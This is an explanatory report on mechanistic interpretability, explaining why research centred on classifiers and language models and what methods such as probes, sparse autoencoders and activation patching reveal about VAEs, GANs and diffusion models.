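# Mechanistic interpretability of generative models: why research began with classifiers and language models, and what is known about VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

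## What separates a discriminative network from a generative one, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer either?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights from examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that engineers therefore specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Researchers have to discover its inner workings afterwards.

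Most mechanistic interpretability research has been on image classifiers, which label pictures, and language models, which predict text. Researchers have looked much less at networks that produce pictures. The old statistical distinction between discriminative and generative models partly describes the difference between these groups, though language models fit it badly.

### Two kinds of probability

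A discriminative model captures p(y|x), the probability of a label y, such as "dog", given a piece of data x, such as a photograph. A generative model captures p(x), the probability of the data itself, or the joint probability p(x, y) where labels exist. Since p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x), a model of the joint probability captures both what a classifier does and the distribution of the data. Google's *Background*, a teaching page on generative models, illustrates the difference with images. A classifier can separate "sailboat" from "not sailboat" by a few patterns, while a model that generates pictures has to capture that boats tend to appear near water and that eyes do not appear on foreheads.

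The extra difficulty shows up in the arithmetic. Probabilities must add up to one. A classifier with a thousand labels meets this condition easily: it computes a thousand raw scores, exponentiates them and divides each by the total, an operation known as softmax. Applied to whole images, the same recipe gives

p(x) = exp(E(x)) / ∫ exp(E(x′)) dx′,

where E(x) is the network's raw score for image x and the integral runs over every possible image. For most high-dimensional data nobody can compute that integral. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the mathematics of these systems, treats the obstacle as a central reason why so many families of generative model exist: each has its own way around it. Some never produce a probability at all and simply learn to imitate the data.

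### The awkward case of language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and rests on an identity that holds for any sequence:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_L|x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, presents this factorisation as central to next-token prediction. The left-hand side is p(x) for a whole text, so a language model is generative by the textbook definition. But every factor on the right is the probability of one item from a fixed list, given everything before it, which has the same form as p(y|x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that an autoregressive model, which predicts items one after another, must be a probabilistic classifier over its vocabulary when those items are discrete, as words are. Each forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) is therefore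 a classification, and softmax takes little compute here too.

This explains why two papers on variational autoencoders call language models discriminative. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as its example of "discriminative architectures". *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), by the same team, counts two well-known findings about language models as progress on discriminative ones. One is the induction head, a component that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The other is a mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, that picks the right name to complete a sentence. The label is wrong in the statistical sense of the word, and "transformer" cannot mark the boundary because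 some image generators are transformers too. But the contrast Roy and colleagues draw between a discrete prediction and a high-dimensional reconstruction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to explain a network's output.

GPT-2 scores about 50,000 tokens per pass. All those scores describe a single choice, so a researcher can ask why "Paris" scored higher than "Rome" and look for the parts of the network responsible. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes an image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, one for each of three colours at each point. A 512 by 512 image has 786,432 numbers, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

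Lu observes that autoregressive models and diffusion models, the leading kind of image generator, both take more than one pass to finish their output. An autoregressive language model fixes one token per pass, whereas a diffusion model revises the entire picture each time.

From here on, this report uses the practical distinction, in which a "discriminative network" maps an input to a label or a short list of scores, and a "generative model", unless the text says otherwise, produces images or other high-dimensional data. Language models are named separately and grouped with classifiers when the question is what a single pass computes. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that generates images pixel by pixel, would fit both groups.

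### How three families produce an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a short code whose entries are called latent variables, giving a mean and a spread for each entry rather than a single value. The decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random using these means and spreads. Training balances accurate rebuilding against keeping the codes close to a standard bell curve. Generating a new image requires only the decoder, which runs once on a code drawn from that bell curve. The results tend to be blurry because a decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of all the images that could share a code.

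A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other on the objective

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

in which the first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. The discriminator improves by telling the two apart and the generator by making that harder. The discriminator is thus a discriminative network in the ordinary sense, used as a training device. Generation needs only the generator, in one pass. A GAN never computes p(x), and its training is notoriously unstable.

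Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε to get x_t = a·x₀ + s·ε, where a and s set the proportions, and adjusts a network to predict ε from x_t. Since x₀ = (x_t − s·ε)/a, predicting the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, so the network is called a denoiser. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, often dozens of times, removing part of the noise each time. Each application is one denoising step.

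A text-to-image system has further parts. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes them for the Stable Diffusion series. A text encoder, a separate network such as CLIP or T5, turns the prompt into vectors. In the early versions, the denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network (one that slides small pattern detectors across the picture). It shrinks the image representation and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. An operation called cross-attention brings information from the prompt into each image position. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

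Most current systems also run this process in a compressed image space. An autoencoder first learns to compress and restore pictures, and the denoiser then works only on the compressed version. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 grid, or 16,384 numbers. That is fewer than GPT-2's 50,000 scores, so output size can't be the whole difference between the two. The 16,384 numbers must together form one coherent picture, whereas GPT-2's scores rank the options for a single next token.

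### Taking a network apart

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a system into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. These steps apply to engines and software as well as to networks. When a test fails on a network, either the hypothesis was wrong or the network was divided into the wrong parts.

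To reverse-engineer a network, researchers study its activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way from input to output. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input, so a photograph of a dog and one of a bus produce different activations from the same weights. The obvious part to study is the unit, a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a single channel. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal unit that takes a large value at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards blue things when an experimenter raises its value.

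Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have therefore moved from units to features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something a person can name. In a network that draws faces, shifting the activations along one direction might add a smile even though no single unit stands for smiling. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction gives the feature's strength. The idea that networks store concepts as directions is safest to treat as Barez and colleagues do, as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

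The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both appear at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together, but it makes each unit take part in representing several features. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and polysemantic units can also arise without it.

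A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, z holds their strengths and the λ term pushes most strengths to zero. For a layer of 1,000 numbers the dictionary might have 8,000 entries, of which a few dozen are active on any one input; a street scene at night could activate one for headlights and one for wet tarmac. The dictionary is not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, which ought to make anyone cautious about calling a given entry the network's own concept.

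An SAE uses a few sparse features to describe a layer's activations at one point. A transcoder also uses a few sparse features, but it describes the layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input. For example, an SAE might show that "wheel" is present in the output, while a transcoder could connect "wheel" to the rims and spokes in the input that gave rise to it.

Connections of this kind form circuits, which are sets of internal components that together carry out one identifiable task. In the standard small example, a language model is given the sequence A B C A B and should continue with C. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies to each position a record of the token before it, so C's position holds a record of B. A later attention head, the induction head, attends from the second B to the position with that record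 and raises C's score as the next token.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A linear probe, the easiest test of what a layer contains, is a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a photograph shows an indoor or outdoor scene. High accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property.

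One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. If the first probe reaches 90 per cent accuracy and the second reaches 85, most of the first probe's success reflects its own capacity to fit data. This control makes claims that information is present in a network more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

To show that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene. Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. If a classifier then stops recognising dogs but still recognises buses, the component mattered for recognising dogs. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. For example, if an image generator is given "a red cube" in one run and "a blue cube" in another, and copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second turns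 the blue cube red, those activations carry colour information that the rest of the network uses. Roy and colleagues apply activation patching to VAEs by replacing a neuron's value for one image with its value for another and measuring how the reconstruction changes.

A probe can also serve as the starting point for an intervention. If w is the direction the indoor–outdoor probe found, then

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

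is the same activation with that direction removed. If the network now confuses kitchens with gardens, it was probably relying on the information, although imperfect removal can damage neighbouring concepts too. If nothing changes, the result is weaker than it looks, because a second copy may survive elsewhere in the network. Redundancy of this sort also limits what one can claim for a circuit. Ideally, removing it would destroy the behaviour and running it alone would reproduce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small, and that they typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study.

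## How did the field come to study image classifiers first and language models next?

The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020, when machine learning research still focused mostly on computer vision. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) cite a count of that year's papers at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Over three times as many papers referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Researchers treated image classification as the standard problem and language as an application, so those who wanted to explain neural networks usually studied image classifiers.

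The usual tool was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to a decision. In its simplest form, it takes the score s that a classifier gives to a label such as "dog" and computes, for every pixel xᵢ,

Mᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|,

which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. High values might cluster around the dog's snout. Classifiers suit this method because they supply one score per label to differentiate. But the map leaves out everything that happens between the pixels and the score, and by 2020 many researchers doubted that it explained even the decision. Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 that some popular methods draw almost the same map after an experimenter replaces the network's trained weights with random ones.

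A smaller line of work looked at the units themselves. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus found ways in 2014 to visualise what AlexNet, an influential image classifier, had learned. Its early layers detected edges, and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. From 2017, Chris Olah and others published similar visualisations in the online journal Distill and argued that networks contain features people can recognise.

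### The Circuits thread

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers published in Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The series studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods.

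The thread's approach was to read a network's weights. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel in the next layer. Activity at a position with a positive weight excites the later channel, and activity at a position with a negative weight inhibits it. One of the thread's best-known examples is a channel that detects cars. An earlier channel for windows excites it from the upper part of the grid and one for wheels excites it from the lower part, so the weights amount to a rough description of a car, with windows above wheels. This account applies to every photograph the network processes, whereas a saliency map would show which pixels made one photograph count as a car.

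The thread also proposed that similar features and circuits recur across networks, a hypothesis called universality. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), points out that if this is true, findings from small models may carry over to large ones. The choice of a first network would also matter less, but studying a handful of classifiers could hardly show that universality extended to networks that generate images.

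### The move to language

Researchers from the Circuits thread then moved to Anthropic, where in 2021 they started the Transformer Circuits thread, a successor about language models. By then GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had drawn many researchers from other areas into language research. The new thread's first paper, by Elhage and colleagues, gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering the computations of transformers, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Taken literally, this definition excluded the convolutional classifier that the field had first studied, as well as every VAE and GAN built from convolutions.

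But other researchers were already studying how language models work. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues inspected recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019 others used probes to identify the grammatical information in such networks. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to this research, took place in 2018, and the ACL added an interpretability track to its conference in 2020. The move from image classifiers to language models is therefore the history of one group of researchers, the group that gave the field its name.

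Saphra and Wiegreffe call the result a historical accident. Circuit analysis broke with the dominant method in computer vision, but in language it continued existing work on probes, attention maps and single neurons. Several of the researchers doing that work complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. The newcomers did contribute the induction head, a mechanism that depends on two attention heads working together, whereas earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. But they had left image models to work on language models, which another group was already studying.

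### Why newcomers stayed with language models

Many people who joined after 2021 came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI safety community opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021, became a main route into the field. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants. By 2025 the community was large enough for a workshop at NeurIPS, another major conference,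 to attract over 600 people (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Saphra and Wiegreffe do not divide the grants by type of model, so their evidence explains the growth of the community better than its preference for language models. Concern about risk explains that preference more directly. Someone who fears a system that can reason, plan and persuade people has a much stronger reason to study the inner workings of a language model than those of a network that generates images of bedrooms.

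The safety community did support some work on vision. Sonia Joseph, a doctoral student at the Mila institute in Montreal, developed Prisma, a software library for looking inside vision models. She did part of the work within MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and in collaboration with Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the field. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph (2024) credits the funding to her university lab, Canadian research grants and South Park Commons, a technology community.

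Her post also shows how the early lead of language model research sustains itself. Prisma is an adaptation of TransformerLens, a library for language models, and Joseph advises people who want to work on vision to get a strong grounding in language models first. Anyone who follows that advice learns and practises methods designed for text, on models that already have the best tools. To study another kind of network, they have to rebuild some of those tools.

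Many of the people who knew image and video generators best worked outside the mechanistic interpretability community. Joseph later joined the video generation team at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, which was known for its work on vision. She writes in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* that most people there were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, although the laboratory had long done its own version of interpretability research.

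### How uneven the attention is

Sharkey and colleagues noted in their January 2025 review that most of the work covers a few model families. In February 2025, Lin and colleagues described a substantial gap between what researchers understood about language models and what they understood about multimodal models, including text-to-image systems. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that the field's classic methods focus almost entirely on transformers and that diffusion models remain poorly understood.

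These are expert judgements, not counts. The closest to a count is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models. A language model extracted them from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Language models and vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, were by far the most studied, and researchers strongly favoured the Llama, GPT and Mistral families.

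The catalogue covers far more than mechanistic work, and its rules probably work against image generators. It includes only findings about models that existed before the study, which excludes small VAEs and GANs that researchers train in order to analyze them. The preference for language still appears in the catalogue even though the screening did not depend on the word "mechanistic" and "stable diffusion" was among the model names that raised a paper's score.

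Many of the findings concern GPT models whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Outsiders can't ablate or patch anything inside them, so those researchers can't have chosen GPT because its internals were easy to study. They presumably chose it because it was important and widely used. The same motive could lead researchers who do study internals to pick an open language model over an open image generator, whatever the technical merits of each.

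Reviews of mechanistic work are a poor guide to the size of the gap because of how reviewers select material. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones between 2020 and 2023. Eight involve language models or small transformers, one involves the image classifier InceptionV1, and the other two are a study of superposition in toy models and a theoretical framework. None involves an image generator, but a list of milestones will mostly contain language models when the field is largely devoted to them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent review, gives priority to transformers and includes related architectures only when they are relevant to its methods. A diffusion transformer could qualify, while including a study of a GAN would be at the reviewers' discretion.

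Image classifiers, like generators, have had to compete with language models for researchers' attention since 2021, even though classifiers have a longer history of interpretability research, including the Circuits thread. In their plans on the funding platform Manifund, the organisers of the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision complained that most interpretability research was shifting to language, leaving a gap in the understanding of vision models.

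### Research under other names

Some research on generators is missing from these accounts because nobody called it mechanistic. In 2018, well over a year before the Circuits thread, David Bau and colleagues switched off units inside a GAN and made trees disappear from the scenes it generated. Readers treated the study as computer vision and image editing research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four definitions of mechanistic interpretability, and whether the GAN study counts depends on which one is used. The narrow technical definition requires an account of causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical definition covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural definition covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the broad cultural definition covers all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.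 The GAN study intervened on internal units and observed the effect on the output, so it easily meets the broad technical definition and probably meets the narrow one. It fails only the narrow cultural definition, because it came from outside that community. Bau later helped organise a series of mechanistic interpretability workshops in New England.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had the same difficulty when they searched publication databases. In Web of Science, "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 works for 2024, while "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23. They attribute the low figure partly to researchers who do relevant work without knowing the term, and partly to the common practice in the field of publishing on blogs.

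In her later post, Joseph also says she is unsure how far research on circuits and sparse autoencoders is rederiving earlier work on causal inference and disentanglement. Disentanglement is the attempt to make each latent variable control one property, such as the angle of a face or the colour of a car, and much of that research used VAEs. People have begun to call such work mechanistic, which hardly anyone would have done ten years ago. CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), the proceedings of a CVPR workshop, includes a paper by TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel on moving through a disentangled latent space of Stable Diffusion to generate medical images.

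Correcting the labels would add a lot of work on generators to the record, particularly from before 2020. It would probably not narrow the gap with language models much, because it would also add years of probing and neuron studies from the ACL community, which rarely used the word either.

### The argument over priorities

Joseph's 2024 post announcing Prisma on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, started an argument about whether the imbalance mattered. She reasoned that artificial general intelligence will handle images and other data as well as text, so developing interpretability beyond language was "crucial". As examples of rapid progress, she cited Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and the language models Gemini and Claude 3, which also accept images.

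One commenter thought "crucial" was far too strong. The commenter called research on a variety of networks a reasonable way to diversify, but said mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared this to fusion power, where many countries will eventually need plants but the main task today is to show that one can work at all. The commenter also saw no reason to expect that a method would solve the problem for language and then fail for vision, but agreed that someone should check. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and might present the project differently in future.

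This objection reflects a broader view in the community, which the commenter did not state, that language models deserve priority because the danger comes from them.

Joseph's forecast was sound, and leading language models already accepted images when she wrote. But a system that reads images needs a vision encoder, and Prisma was built for vision transformers that classify pictures and for CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, neither of which generates images. Her argument applies to diffusion models only if the systems people worry about produce images by removing noise. Even then, the planning that worries them might happen in a language model that just passes a prompt to the image generator. Someone could accept everything Joseph says about multimodal AI and still leave diffusion models for later, as she did. She called them the next obvious frontier but expected them to require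 a larger conceptual leap because they work in many denoising steps.

Her own experiments partly support the sceptical commenter. Activation patching worked on a vision transformer much as it does on a language model: changing the output of a single attention head switched the classification of an image from tabby cat to Border collie. But other methods had to be adapted. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, whereas image patches can all exchange information with each other, so the direction of flow is harder to trace. Causal tests also often compare a normal input with a corrupted one, and Rudman writes in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers lacked good ways to corrupt an image. He and his collaborators devised one for models that combine images and text, so overcoming this obstacle took a new technique rather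 than a new theory. Results on vision transformers cannot show whether the same is true of denoisers.

The commenter's complaint about usefulness still seems reasonable. More than two years later, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. But this is not a reason to study language models in particular. If the main problem is showing that reverse engineering can work at all, researchers should pick whichever network gives them the best chance, and that could well be an image model.

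Another commenter in the thread made almost the same argument. Image generators are far smaller than language models of comparable ability, so there is less to explain. The autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion is much smaller still, and its correct output is known because it should reproduce its input image, whereas nobody knows the ideal scores for the next word in a sentence. The commenter also suspected that familiar words were holding back research on language models, because researchers look for circuits that match concepts they can already name. Image generators clearly handle aspects of light, texture and composition that people recognise but have no words for, and the commenter expected language models to contain similarly nameless concepts.

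The point about size and known answers is the best argument in the thread for working on image generators, because it doesn't depend on what future AI will look like or where the danger lies. It is strongest for the autoencoder. The denoiser mostly lacks the advantage of a known answer, since a prompt such as "a red cube on a table" has countless acceptable pictures. The lack of ready-made names also makes the work harder, because a researcher who finds an unfamiliar feature has to work out what it represents before testing whether that explanation is right.

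## Which technical features make a classifier or a next-token predictor easier to take apart?

The best-known circuit in a language model performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads produce that answer in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model. This case has nearly every feature that makes language models convenient to study, and most of those features are missing or weaker in image generators.

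### The indirect-object circuit

The team reduced GPT-2's behaviour to one number, the difference between its raw scores, or logits, for the two names:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

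Activation patching can show which components produce this difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. It needs a second prompt that differs in one respect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the original (clean) prompt and stores its activations, runs the altered (corrupted) prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation copied from the clean run. The patching score is

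(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose LD is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the corrupted run's LD to 1.4. The score is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.7, so that head's output restores 70 per cent of the difference. A score of 0 means the copy had no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching in this direction tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary.

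Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement that patches only the connection between chosen components, and worked backwards from the logits. They found that some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including some that play supporting or backup roles. That is 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads, but each head matters only at certain words, so the circuit covers 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a word position.

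To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of it.

The 87 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. When the team switched off the main name-copying heads, backup heads took over and the difference fell by only 5 per cent. A search for damaging combinations also found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable ways of ablating the rest of the model and got scores above 100 per cent and below 0. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely. A numerical score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but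 a second team was able to find the problem by recomputing this one.

The task is still popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and partly because the prompts vary in controlled ways. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what any patching experiment needs: a clean input, a corrupted input, a place to intervene and a single number to measure. GPT-2 produces that number in one pass, with no extra computation.

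### Finding a number for a picture

A classifier's outputs also give researchers a number to measure, such as the score for "tabby cat" minus the score for "Border collie". No single number in an image generator's output measures how red a cube is or whether a dog is present, so a researcher has to decide what to measure about the picture and then find a tool to measure it.

The crudest measure of how much an intervention changes an image is pixel distance, the average squared difference between two pictures. Moving a striped shirt half a stripe to the left changes nearly every pixel of the shirt, whereas turning a grey cat into a grey rabbit may change far fewer. LPIPS, a distance based on the activations of an image-recognition network, is closer to human judgements of similarity but still measures only how much changed. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) therefore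 combined LPIPS with a measure of what the picture had changed into, to evaluate edits made through sparse autoencoder features in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion.

Segmentation models label every pixel with a class such as "tree" or "sky", so a researcher can count tree pixels before and after an intervention, as Bau and colleagues did with GANs in 2018. Object detectors find and count whole objects. Both can fail on unfamiliar pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the detector-based scores of GenEval, a popular benchmark for image generators, matched human judgement when it came out but were off by as much as 17.7 per cent for newer generators. When *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck images that GenEval had marked as wrong, the two disagreed in every category, including counting, colour and position. Interventions may be a bigger problem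 than new generators, because they can produce things that no detector was trained on, such as half-erased trees.

Detectors can still do well on a narrow question. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negations, 36 people labelled 600 generated images. The detector agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the people agreed with each other at 0.66.

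Comparing CLIP's vectors for a picture and a caption gives a continuous score for anything a caption can describe, including concepts that no detector has a class for. But Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirm that the comparison treats a caption much like an unordered list of words. Someone studying how a generator attaches colours to objects could swap the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere and see almost no change in the score. The image and text vectors do contain information about which colour belongs to which object, and a linear transformation of the text vectors makes it available to the comparison. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) adds that the standard CLIP score is largely insensitive to negation and favours prominent or central objects.

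A similarity score can also fall because the intervention damaged the whole image. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), which studies models that predict an image as a sequence of tokens, guards against this by scoring the target concept and the background separately. Intervening on the 5 per cent of components selected by the method lowered the target score from 0.284 to 0.185 and barely changed the background score, from 0.312 to 0.311. Intervening on a random 5 per cent lowered the target score to 0.252, which might have looked like a partial success, but it also lowered the background score to 0.264. *DynEval* (2026), an automatic evaluator, likewise measures both image quality and the match with the prompt.

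Vision-language models can answer a specific question, such as whether the cube is red. *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between Gemini's ranking of image generators and a human one. But rankings average out errors on single images, and those errors can matter in a circuit experiment, which may depend on a few dozen images. *UniGenBench++* also examined 168 disagreements between Gemini and people, and 53 per cent involved composition or relations between objects, which circuit studies are often about. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) switches to a dedicated measure for style because CLIP and LLaVA, a vision-language model, are less reliable at judging it.

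*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested interventions in FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, and compared such a model's judgements of the results with people's. The two agreed on most questions but differed widely in one experiment, where the intervention was supposed to keep the shape of a baseball bat while removing what makes it recognisable as one. People judged that it had worked in 87.5 per cent of images, and the model in 37.5 per cent. Of 114 stick-like objects that people no longer recognised as baseball bats, the model labelled 53 as clear bats. The intervention still did better than the alternative, but anyone relying on the model alone would have greatly underestimated its effect.

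Researchers check the other measures against human labels. Mazur and colleagues' annotators compared 4,099 pairs of original and altered images without knowing which intervention had produced them. In the five experiments with three annotators, kappa between annotators was 0.71 to 0.80; the other five had only one annotator each. Blind labelling protects against wishful thinking, but it is slow, and a fixed list of answers misses effects that nobody anticipated. The list also turns gradual changes into categories, so a head that makes a cube slightly less red might not change any label. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends treating discrete measures with care and including at least one continuous measure.

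A detector is probably the most practical way to check whether common objects are present. Questions about colour, position or identity need a vision-language model, with people checking a sample from each experiment. A general agreement figure is not enough, as the baseball bat example shows.

Mazur and colleagues also avoid measuring the picture in part of their work, where they instead explain the strength of one internal feature at one position and one denoising step. This strength is as exact a number as a logit, but explaining it accounts for a feature rather than an image, so they still needed labelled pictures to show that the feature mattered.

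### Matched inputs and the random seed

The two GPT-2 prompts differ by one word, and both are ordinary sentences. This matters because how a prompt is corrupted can change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping words with adding random noise to the vectors that represent them. In a test of factual recall, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

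Text-to-image systems allow similar swaps. Surkov and colleagues paired the prompt "a cute little pig with big eyes" with the same prompt about a bunny. But the generator's other input is random starting noise, whose numbers are unlabeled. The noise strongly affects the layout, so different noise can move the pig or turn it round.

To isolate the effect of an intervention, the original and altered images must start from the same noise, which in practice means using the same random seed. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, and that noise must match too. Suppose an intervention lowers a "dog" score by 0.06 whatever the seed. With seed A the score falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and with seed B from 0.22 to 0.16. Comparing the altered image from seed A with the original from seed B would show a rise of 0.02. Different seeds also interfere with patching, because the same grid position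 may contain an ear in one run and a patch of sky in the other, so copying the activation moves content to the wrong place. A single pass of GPT-2 needs no matching of noise, because the same prompt always gives the same logits.

Two images generated from the same seed can still differ in more than the intended edit. Surkov and colleagues started with up to 50 prompt pairs for each of nine kinds of edit. They checked by hand that the relevant content appeared in both images and that a segmentation model picked out only that content. Between 20 and 47 pairs per category passed. When researchers swap the names in a GPT-2 prompt, the template keeps the rest of the text the same.

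One seed is also not enough. Mazur and colleagues strengthened some stray "red" features while FLUX.1 was generating a red apple and a blue cup. The cup turned red with three of the five seeds, and the background changed colour instead with the other two. A sound test compares images generated from the same seed and repeats the comparison over many seeds. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of how to train image generators, scores one image per prompt during training but averages over four in its final evaluation. If the images are independent, averaging over four halves the random error. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, the components found with different seeds overlapped by 89.4 per cent on average, so the location of a concept may vary less between seeds than the images do.

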